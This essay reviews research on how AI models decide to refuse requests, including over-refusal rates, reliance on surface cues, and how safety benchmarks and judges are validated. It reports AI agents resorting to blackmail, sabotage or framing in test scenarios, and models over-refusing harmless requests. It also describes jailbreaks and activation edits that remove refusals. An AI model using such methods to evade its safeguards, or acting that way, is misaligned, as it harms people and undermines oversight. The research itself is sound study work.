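*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes starting safety training during pretraining, and describes genuinely deep alignment as still an open challenge.

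### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, but measurements from 2026 suggest that they make limited use of this chance to reconsider a bad start.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tracked the KL divergence between safety-trained reasoning models and their base models. The divergence was low throughout or declined as the reasoning went on with two existing training methods, STAR-1 and SafeChain, but stayed higher with the paper's own method. *SAVeR²* (2026) likewise reports that its training produces a high, sustained divergence on harmful requests and a low one on general tasks.

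In six Qwen reasoning models, Weng and colleagues found that probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but the push towards refusal words stayed weak until the final answer began, when it rose sharply. This is partly due to the measure, since a model has no reason to write "I'm sorry" in the middle of its reasoning, even if that reasoning has already settled on refusal.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) avoided this problem by looking at the final outcome. In tests on four open models, including Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. When the researchers fixed the first 20% of the reasoning and let the model finish several times, it nearly always reached the same outcome.

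Ri and colleagues found that reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance in 15% to 34% of cases, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the outcome. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. It did not reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any model.

An early decision can still be a good one, since a model has read the whole request before it starts to reason and, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge, many requests are clear enough to judge at once. More worryingly, they found that safety training mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. A method called ThinkSafe reduced Qwen3's compliance with harmful requests from 87% to 31% but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 45%. STAR-1 had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20b, which refused fewer harmless requests but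 complied with far more harmful ones.

These trade-offs also make the KL results harder to interpret, because a model that had learned to keep refusing everything could diverge from its base model as steadily as one that kept judging harm well. *DeShortcut-Align* reports some evidence against that explanation of its own results, since over-refusal in a small Qwen3 model fell from 34% to 28%.

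## What sets off a refusal in an aligned model

Safety training links some feature of a request to the opening words of a refusal. That feature could be the harm the request would do, or a word or sentence form that often accompanied harmful requests in training. LIMA made mistakes more often when the malicious intent was implicit, which is weak evidence that it relied on surface cues, but the mistakes were far too few to be conclusive.

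### One alarming word in an ordinary request

*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) tested whether chat models take a young user's age into account. Each request came with a note that the user was a teenager. An LLM judge marked an answer as inappropriate if, for example, it recommended a film or series rated for adults. The judge always counted refusals and safer suggestions as appropriate.

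The models did much better on 43 requests about alcohol, vaping or sex than on 75 ordinary requests for films and series. The two sets differ in more than wording, so the researchers also changed a single adjective in each ordinary request. For instance, "a good movie" became "an explicit movie", and they repeated the test with "naughty" and "vulgar". The table gives the percentage of inappropriate answers.

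| Model | Alcohol, vaping or sex | Films and series, original | With "explicit" | With "naughty" | With "vulgar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 44.0 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.7 | 58.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6 | 33.3 | 90.7 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 12B | 11.6 | 85.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 60.5 | 94.7 | 74.7 | 56.0 | 65.3 |
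| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 22.7 | 46.7 |

In four models, asking for "explicit" or "naughty" films made the answers much safer. None of the changes for Claude Haiku 4.5 was statistically significant, nor was the effect of "vulgar" on GPT-5.4-mini. In the two models whose answers the researchers sorted by type, the added word turned many plain recommendations into refusals, some followed by more suitable films. Gemini 3 Flash's answers became less safe, presumably because it supplied what the user asked for.

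This looks like reliance on surface cues. Both versions included the same note about the user's age, but it often had no effect on the models' responses unless an alarming word also appeared.

But the substituted word also changes the meaning of the request, a possibility Misra and colleagues acknowledge. A model should decline to recommend an explicit film to a teenager, so the refusal may be correct. The clear mistakes are in the answers to the original requests, which called for a suitable film rather than a refusal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models overlook a user's age than that they refuse because of a word. A request for a film about a naughty puppy would be a useful control, since it contains the word but asks for something harmless.

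The judge also applied a strict standard, counting any R-rated film as inappropriate, although American cinemas admit 17-year-olds to such films and "teen" can mean an 18- or 19-year-old.

### Tracing the word through the network

The researchers used activation patching to find out how the added word affects the answer. They ran a model on one version of a request and saved the activations at the changed word. They then ran it on the other version, replaced the activations at that word in one layer with the saved ones, and let the model finish its answer. If the answer changed, the activations at that word and layer carried information that affected it.

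Misra and colleagues patched layers in both directions for 51 pairs of requests, in Gemma 12B and Qwen3.5 4B. Patching the early layers moved the rate of inappropriate answers towards that of the other version. By the middle layers, patching had no effect. Since earlier research associates early layers with word-level processing, they suggest that the word may trigger safety behaviour whatever the wider context.

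The result gives little support for that conclusion. Patching a word's activations in the first layers is nearly the same as replacing the word, so it should have nearly the same effect. By the later layers, later tokens have already drawn information from the word, so patching at its position has little effect. The experiment shows at which layers this information moves to other tokens, but not how the model then uses it. A model that understood the whole request could therefore show the same pattern.

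### How often current models refuse harmless requests

If alarming words alone set off refusals, models should refuse many harmless requests that contain them, and in 2023 some did. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions in XSTest, each of which uses words similar to those in a harmful question.

Rates on that test are now close to zero. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public tests to six models in August 2026. A refusal counted only if two LLM judges from other companies classified the response as one. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused and, for Opus 5, the percentage blocked by a separate classifier that Anthropic runs.

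| Model | XSTest, harmless | OR-Bench-Hard, harmless | FalseReject, harmless | HarmBench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Opus 5, blocked by classifier | 1.2 | 17.4 | 13.0 | 34.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

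The XSTest figures rule out simple keyword matching as the cause of refusals in these models, at least for questions as familiar as those have become. The models still refuse many prompts labelled harmless in the newer tests, which could be because they react to subtler cues or because some of those prompts are really borderline. Part of the difference between models is how readily they refuse overall. In both newer tests, Haiku 4.5 refused the largest number of prompts labelled harmless, but also the largest number of harmful ones.

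Counting refusals by their wording would have given different results. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, so a search for stock opening phrases gave it a refusal rate of 32.8% across all the prompts, compared with the judges' 20.9%. Opus 5 declines in a more conversational way, so the search found too few refusals (7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%).

Jordan also tested more directly what models react to. The test took 265 requests that a model sometimes refused, all from the harmless and controversial sets and all asking for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan rewrote each one to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The model then complied on all four attempts in 263 cases, compared with about 29 expected by chance if the rewriting had made no difference. So these refusals depended on what the user wanted to receive,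 and a sensitive topic was not enough to cause one. However, the rewrites also replaced commands to write or produce something, so sentence form may have contributed.

### Refusals that come from a separate classifier

Anthropic's classifier caused about half of Opus 5's refusals in Jordan's test. It blocked 794 prompts, 517 of them labelled harmless by the benchmarks they came from, and the model itself refused another 790. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier caused nearly three quarters of the over-refusal a user would see.

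This is why very different figures for similar models can all be correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 measures how often models refuse sensitive but harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the production classifiers. Fable 5, the previous model, refused 0.01% of them without a system prompt. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. In *RefusalBench* (2026), an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, refused 55 of 60 attempts at 12 harmless biology prompts, though a classifier may also have caused some of those refusals.

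In fields such as cybersecurity and biology, the topic alone can trigger a block. This is partly intentional. Anthropic writes that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless uses. A deliberately broad rule affects a biology student in the same way as a shortcut the classifier learned by accident, but better training data wouldn't necessarily remove the rule.

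A model can also have a low over-refusal rate just because it has become more permissive. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests, but it responded safely to only 94.7% of harmful ones, down from 96.9% for Fable 5. In the consumer app, over-refusal fell from 0.59% to 0.34% while the share of safe responses to harmful requests stayed at 99.5%, which is better evidence that the model improved at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

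### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Counting refusals can't show whether a model that refuses a harmless request has mistaken it for a harmful one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues investigated this by looking at activations.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a direction in a model's activation space by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations made chat models stop refusing many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers often assumed that the direction also represented harmfulness.

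Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. They had noticed that models often stop refusing if the markers are removed, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those markers.

At each place, they averaged the activations for harmful requests the model refused and for harmless requests it answered, then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests the model had answered were closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests it had refused were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model would refuse them.

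A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Some jailbreaks seem to work by weakening the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. A model can also refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

To test whether these signals affect behaviour, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction by the same kind of subtraction, using the activations at the end of the request. They then steered the models by adding a multiple of this direction to their activations while they processed other requests. Steering a harmless request along either direction made the models refuse, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two directions by refusals alone.

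The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Now recognising harm and using words of refusal lead to opposite answers. Zhao and colleagues give these two examples in their slides:

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
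| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | "No" |

The first row is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than produce refusals. If the direction only made the model refuse, it would have pushed the answer towards "No".

The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, since the answer for the cake stays "No". But the direction also produces "No" for the bomb, so it may push the model towards negative words regardless of its judgement. When a reader raised a similar question in the comments on the online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers agreed that the direction mostly elicits refusal words and may not represent a decision to decline.

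### How far this counts against the cue account

These experiments are the best evidence so far that aligned models detect more than surface cues. When a model refuses a harmless request, some cue in the request has presumably set off the refusal. If the model had detected only that cue, its activations should have been closer to those for harmful requests. They were closer to those for harmless requests, so the model had information that its refusal didn't reflect.

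The harmfulness signal also persisted through some changes in wording. Zhao and colleagues built a safety classifier from the signal and tested it on harmful requests reworded as persuasive appeals. In Qwen2, the classifier correctly classified 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests changed its answers but barely changed the signal. Aziz and colleagues found a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal across languages.

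As with any probe, a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could still partly reflect topic or sentence form. According to the summary, the harmfulness direction varies across kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. This could mean that the model has several concepts of harm, or that the method has found a set of topic detectors. Minimal pairs within each topic would help distinguish these two explanations.

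Zhao and colleagues also report that the two directions are almost perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). This adds little by itself, because Llorente-Saguer's two probes also pointed in very different directions even though both were trained to detect harmful prompts.

Later research supports the separation but complicates it. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions can be found in five model families, and that some jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness signal itself, so the model fails to recognise the harm. It also reports that fine-tuning models to link the two signals more closely improves resistance to attacks without increasing over-refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes the premise that a single direction accounts for refusal.

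If models do encode harm better than they act on it, safety training has to strengthen the link between what they encode and what they do. It could try to do this by teaching models the reasons for refusing as well as the refusals.

### Training on reasons

OpenAI's version of this idea, deliberative alignment, teaches a reasoning model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The company reported that the method made its models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Improvement on both measures suggests that refusals came to depend more on the substance of a request, and not just that the models became more or less cautious. However, OpenAI also used the method on gpt-oss-20b, one of the models in which Ri and colleagues could usually predict a refusal from the first token of the reasoning. The training may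 have improved that early judgement, but the written reasoning seems to have changed the outcome less often than the method's name suggests.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates reasons from refusals more cleanly by dividing the answers used in safety training into a refusal statement, such as an apology, and a rationale that explains the problem. It trains models on the statement, the rationale or both, and tests them on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful. The paper presents this as a way to reduce false refusals. The reasoning is that a rationale has to mention what is wrong with the particular request, while a stock apology is the same for every harmful one.

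A written constitution plays a central part in how Anthropic trains its models. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), dates from January 2026 and describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of this approach, using fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

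Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these scenarios. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The gap between the two datasets remained when they had the same number of examples.

In a result more relevant to shortcuts, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The test scenarios look quite different, because in them the AI itself faces the dilemma. The conversations still worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times larger, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Evidently, training on scenarios that resemble the test can suppress bad behaviour on the test without changing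 much elsewhere. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

In a smaller experiment, Anthropic isolated the effect of the stated reasons by training models first on documents that described different values, and then on identical examples of preferences between cheeses. Each model then applied the values from its own documents to unrelated subjects such as art and transport. Because the examples were the same, the stated reasons must have determined what the models learned from them.

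None of Anthropic's experiments measured refusals of users' requests. An agent that decides against blackmail has to recognize for itself that an available action is wrong, whereas a model that refuses a request has to judge someone else's purpose, often from a single sentence. Recent Claude models have low over-refusal rates, but no one has published a comparison with the same models trained without the constitution, so these rates don't show whether the constitution made a difference. Results for released models are also mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

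## What reliance on cues means for the validity of safety scores

Developers cite safety scores when they release models, and the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A score supports these uses only if it measures what its readers think it measures. Both the system being tested and the classifier that grades it may rely on surface cues, and either can undermine the score's validity.

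### What a safety score is meant to measure

Harmfulness can't be measured as directly as a ruler measures height. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls such a quality a construct, which researchers have to infer from things they can observe. Construct validity is how meaningful and useful the resulting measurements are as measures of that construct.

In one of their examples, health care cost closely resembles a surface cue. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care with a model that predicts future costs, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs cost the most. Cost does tend to rise with need, but patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, because Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with similar needs. A model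 could therefore predict costs very accurately and still select the wrong patients.

Several of the kinds of evidence that Jacobs and Wallach describe apply directly to safety tests:

- **Content validity:** the test covers the whole construct and nothing else. A set of harmful requests that all contain alarming words leaves out harm in plain language.
- **Convergent validity:** the scores agree with other, already validated measures of the same thing.
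- **Discriminant validity:** the scores don't follow something they shouldn't, such as politeness.
- **Predictive validity:** the scores predict related outcomes outside the test, such as harm in actual use.

Benchmark developers often provide little of this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53% offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the review gives "harmlessness" as an example.

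A safety score can depend heavily on how "unsafe" is defined. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected 13 models' answers to the prompts of five safety benchmarks, then graded every answer with all five benchmarks' scorers. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe. Neither scorer is necessarily wrong, but they measure different things. The first counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the second requires specific harmful details.

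Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. For fraud, benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For privacy, the correlation was only 0.29. Within a single benchmark, privacy rankings had an average correlation of 0.69 with rankings for other harms. A model's privacy ranking therefore depended more on the benchmark than on anything specific to privacy.

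### Two classifiers with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has 500 harmful texts and 500 harmless ones, and a cue, such as an alarming word, appears in 475 of the harmful texts and 25 of the harmless ones. A classifier that flags a text if and only if it contains the cue is 95% accurate. A classifier that judges the substance is also 95% accurate if it misjudges 5% of the texts with the cue and 5% of those without it.

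The classifiers then receive 1,000 new texts in which the cue is unrelated to harm, so it appears in half of the harmful texts and half of the harmless ones. In a third set, harmless texts usually contain the cue and harmful ones usually don't.

| Test set | Texts where cue and label match | Cue classifier (%) | Substance classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Cue unrelated to harm | 500 | 50 | 95 |
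| Cue reversed | 50 | 5 | 95 |

Most real classifiers probably fall somewhere between these two. If a classifier's accuracy is $a$ on texts where the cue matches the label and $b$ on the others, and the share of matching texts is $q$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)b$$

A classifier with $a$ = 98% and $b$ = 40% would also score 95% on the original benchmark, but 69% where the cue is unrelated to harm.

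Researchers could have distinguished these classifiers using the original benchmark, because the cue and the label disagree in 50 of its texts. The cue classifier gets all 50 wrong, while the substance classifier gets two or three wrong. But researchers can pick out those texts only if they already suspect the cue, and a classifier may use a cue that nobody has thought of.

### Rare harm and false alarms

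Cue reliance matters more when harm is rare, because harmless texts that contain the cue can far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and a guard model catches 90 of them. Its false positive rate is 2% on ordinary traffic. Then the mix of requests changes, perhaps because novelists or security researchers start using the service, and alarming words in harmless requests raise that rate to 10%.

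| | 2% false positive rate | 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 1,998 | 9,990 |
| Precision on this traffic | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Precision on a balanced benchmark | 97.8% | 90.0% |

Human reviewers would have to read about 23 flagged requests to find a harmful one in the first case and 112 in the second. The same change would look minor on a balanced benchmark.

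The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false positive rate. The share varies widely by type of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, give estimates from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, that range from 0.05% for self-harm to 5.9% for sexual content. With 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, a detector's precision would be about 2% for self-harm and 74% for sexual content. A benchmark that contains equal numbers of both would not reveal the difference.

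### When prompts, models and judges share a cue

Researchers often check a new test against existing ones. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this gives a false sense of security if nobody has properly validated the existing tests. A score that predicts crime from arrest records will agree with other scores based on arrests, and they will all miss crimes that led to no arrest.

A safety test can be circular. Suppose every harmful prompt contains an alarming word, the model apologises whenever a prompt contains one, and the judge marks any answer with an apology as safe. The model would get a perfect safety score even though nothing in the process assessed harm. A second benchmark built the same way would give the same score, but that agreement wouldn't show that the score is valid.

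Each part of this example has some basis in practice. The prompts in HarmEval, one of the benchmarks in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, were selected with an older toxicity classifier, which favored highly toxic wording. Aligned models learn stock refusals, and some LLM judges have strongly preferred apologies. Judges can also react to wording that signals compliance. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that one judge gave an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1 to answers that promised a step-by-step guide and then stopped, even though it was instructed to treat such answers as harmless.

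Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found signs in a much larger collection that benchmarks agree partly because they share a method. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge predicted their agreement better than whether they claimed to measure the same concept. This doesn't prove that the judges share a bias, because benchmarks with LLM judges also ask for free-form answers, which may require different abilities from multiple-choice questions.

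Over-refusal tests can help distinguish recognising harm from reacting to surface cues, because a model that refuses every prompt containing an alarming word will fail them. In Desai and colleagues' data, models that did better on refusal tests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests. If both kinds of test mainly measured how well a model recognises harm, models that recognise it well should do well on both. The scores seem to largely reflect how readily a model refuses.

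Human labels can also avoid this circularity, and they sometimes show that automatic graders disagree about which model is safer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares graders on Llama 2 and Llama 3 under an automated attack. By human labels, the attack succeeded about equally often, in 4.2% of cases for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. HarmBench's classifier made Llama 3 look safer, with rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 2 look safer, with rates of 3.5% and 7.7%. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that people did not count as successes. Of these, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, which a cue made look dangerous.

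*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that LLM judges did only slightly better than chance on average against 6,442 human-checked labels from adversarial tests. They tended to overestimate how often attacks succeeded. An attack can therefore look more effective just because the judge misclassifies the answers it produces. Judges may do much better on ordinary answers, as several recent models did when Zhou and colleagues added refusals and disclaimers.

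### What the AdvBench result can support

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* reports the result that most directly suggests safety training is superficial. A new output layer was enough to remove all measured harm from base versions of Llama 2 on AdvBench. The paper claims only that superficial knowledge is sufficient for safety on its tests, not that safety is fully superficial. Even the narrower claim did not quite hold for Mistral, where some of the safety gap between the base and aligned models remained.

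The test is also circular in the way described above. The output layer learned to imitate an aligned model on 421 AdvBench questions and was tested on 100 others, with a GPT model as the judge. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on overtly alarming wording and contain many near-duplicate requests. The test questions therefore probably had much the same wording as the training questions.

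A layer that made an apology likely for any request in this style could have got a perfect score. The toxicity result has a similar weakness, because the questions and the classifier that graded the answers both came from ToxiGen. Neither test penalised refusing a harmless request.

The result still shows that a shallow change can reproduce refusals of openly harmful requests. To test whether it also reproduces the rest of safety training, researchers could give the aligned model and the modified base model XSTest's matched questions, along with harmful requests in ordinary language. The case for superficial safety would be much stronger if the two models did equally well. If only the aligned model did well, that would mean its safety training had a deeper effect that AdvBench failed to measure.

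### Why relying on cues can be reasonable

A cue is evidence of harm as long as it stays associated with harm. A bank clerk may suspect a scam when a customer stays on the phone while making an unusually large transfer, and will sometimes be right without knowing anything else about the transfer. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity, which mostly concerns whether a measurement is useful, from evidence about what the measurement means, so a cue can be useful even if it is a poor definition of harm.

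A first filter that takes little compute can therefore be useful without detecting harm itself. Among the 100,000 requests, the cue that appears in 95% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones would select 95 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the selected requests are harmful, so blocking them all would mostly block harmless requests. But a slower, more accurate classifier would now need to process only 5,090 requests. The systems described by Kramár et al. and Cunningham et al. also use two stages, though their first stage is a probe rather than a single word.

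This defence depends on people with harmful aims continuing to use the cue. If they stop, their requests never reach the second classifier, however accurate it is. This is more likely with a safety filter than with most classifiers, because the people it blocks have a reason to change their wording. Developers can respond by regularly checking a random sample of the requests the filter let through. The sample has to be large when harm is rare. In this example, even if the filter missed every harmful request, only about one in 1,000 of the requests it let through would be harmful.

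The defence also doesn't account for who bears the errors. The cost model in Jacobs and Wallach's example could have been useful on average while systematically missing many Black patients.

### Three views of understanding

Researchers who say that a classifier does or doesn't "understand" harm can mean quite different things.

On a behavioural view, understanding harm means giving the right verdicts when the wording or the harm changes, and in new situations. Pinneri and Louizos take roughly this view when they describe a guard's confident reversals after paraphrasing as failures of semantic understanding. An advantage of this view is that researchers can test whether a classifier understands harm. But any test is finite, and a table listing the correct verdict for every text in it would pass without anything most people would call understanding.

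On a mechanistic view, detecting harm also requires an internal representation of harm that influences the system's verdicts. Zhao, Huang and colleagues provided evidence of this kind when they strengthened a harmfulness signal in a model, which then answered that a cake recipe could cause harm. But it is hard to tell whether a representation is of harm or of something that usually accompanies it. Researchers can only settle this by changing the inputs and observing what happens, so mechanistic claims still depend partly on behavioural tests.

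Sceptics doubt that success on language tasks shows understanding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning, which they define as a relation between language and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people on separate islands. When one is attacked by a bear and asks for help making a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never connected the words with objects.

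The argument applies less well to guard models because their training includes human labels, which supply some information from outside the text. But a label of "harmful" gives a model little information about what a poisoning is. Defenders of language models also dispute how much a system can learn from form alone.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) cites a survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether such models could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems, and that human understanding relies on concepts and causal models of the world. A safety classifier could therefore sort familiar requests very well and still lack the causal knowledge needed to identify why an unusual plan would hurt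 someone.

### Which safety claims depend on understanding

A claim about past performance doesn't depend on any of these views. If a developer has reliable labels for last month's requests, it can report that a guard caught 90% of the harmful ones, whatever the guard was responding to.

The guard will keep working after users change their wording only if it uses features that stay linked to harm, which developers can test by varying the wording. This can be true even if the sceptics are right, since a system could track those features without understanding in their sense.

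Mechanistic evidence matters more when a claim goes beyond what anyone can test, such as a claim that a model will recognise kinds of harm absent from its training. There is some reason to expect refusals to extend to new cases if they depend on a broad representation of harm, and much less if they depend on separate rules for drugs, weapons and fraud. Even a very human-like understanding of harm would not guarantee refusal, because a model can recognise harm and still comply.

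Even if a classifier understands harm, it may not catch every harmful text. Kezins and colleagues trained a guard based on Llama 3.1 8B that caught all 100 harmful texts in its test set and had an AUROC of 0.99. Yet when they ran their three guards on thousands of texts labelled as harmful, all three scored some of them at 0.07 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The perfect test result is compatible with such misses, because a guard that catches 100 out of 100 texts could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3%, or 300 misses in 10,000 texts.

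### What a valid test reports

Bean and colleagues' checklist asks developers to include reworded items, investigate whether errors come from something other than the quality being tested, and report uncertainty. Khan and Hadfield-Menell say that a safety score should come with the judge model, its instructions and its threshold. In their study, changing the scorer usually altered the share of answers judged unsafe more than changing the prompts did. They call this result suggestive because they tested only 13 models. A safety classifier's report should also include five specific kinds of result.

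Minimal pairs show whether a classifier's verdict changes with the harm when the wording hardly changes. Evaluations should report the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both texts right, because a classifier that ignores the difference still scores 50% on average accuracy. If both texts contain the same cue, the cue classifier in the worked example gets no pairs fully right. The substance classifier gets about 90% of pairs fully right if its errors are independent.

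Paraphrases test whether a classifier's verdict stays the same when the wording changes but the harm does not. Evaluators should report how often a single paraphrase changes the verdict, in which direction, and how often the verdict changes when the classifier is rerun on identical text. People need to check that the paraphrases preserve the harm. Besides automatic paraphrases, Pinneri and Louizos used two small handwritten sets, each with 15 to 18 ways of refusing or agreeing. These sets are too small to estimate an overall error rate, but they leave much less doubt about whether the meaning changed.

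A word-only baseline shows how much of the test a classifier could pass by counting words. Researchers train a word-counting classifier on the same data and report its score next to the main classifier's. They should also report the main classifier's accuracy on the texts that the baseline gets wrong. This accuracy estimates $b$ in the earlier formula when the cue is words in general.

Testing a classifier on texts from unseen sources can reveal that it relies on cues nobody suspected. Fomin compared probes' accuracy on new texts from datasets used in training with their accuracy on datasets left out of training. The difference ranged from about 1 to 25 percentage points across six datasets, so an average can hide a serious failure on one of them. Several standard remedies, including giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

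Results by group show whom the errors affect, and they should cover both the people who write the texts and the people the texts are about. For writers, error rates can depend on dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests safety filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One text filter's rate of blocking harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English. Adding a comparable number of typos did not have the same effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the gap. Prompts in Indian English showed almost no gap, so a single figure for all dialects would be misleading.

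To isolate the effect of the group a text describes, researchers can change only the group named in a sentence. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that one model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the sentences were otherwise identical, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Much of the original gap therefore came from differences between the sentences, such as their wording. But differences in how often the models missed hate against particular groups largely remained. Both the raw and the controlled figures are useful, because losing a harmless post affects a person whether the cause was the name of a group or the way its members write.

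The labels can also be biased. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, but more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If such annotators label both the training and test data, a biased classifier can look accurate for every group.

A test also needs enough items from each small group. Suppose 2% of the harmless texts in a test are in a particular dialect, and a filter blocks 40% of those but 1% of the rest. The filter's overall false positive rate is only 1.8%.
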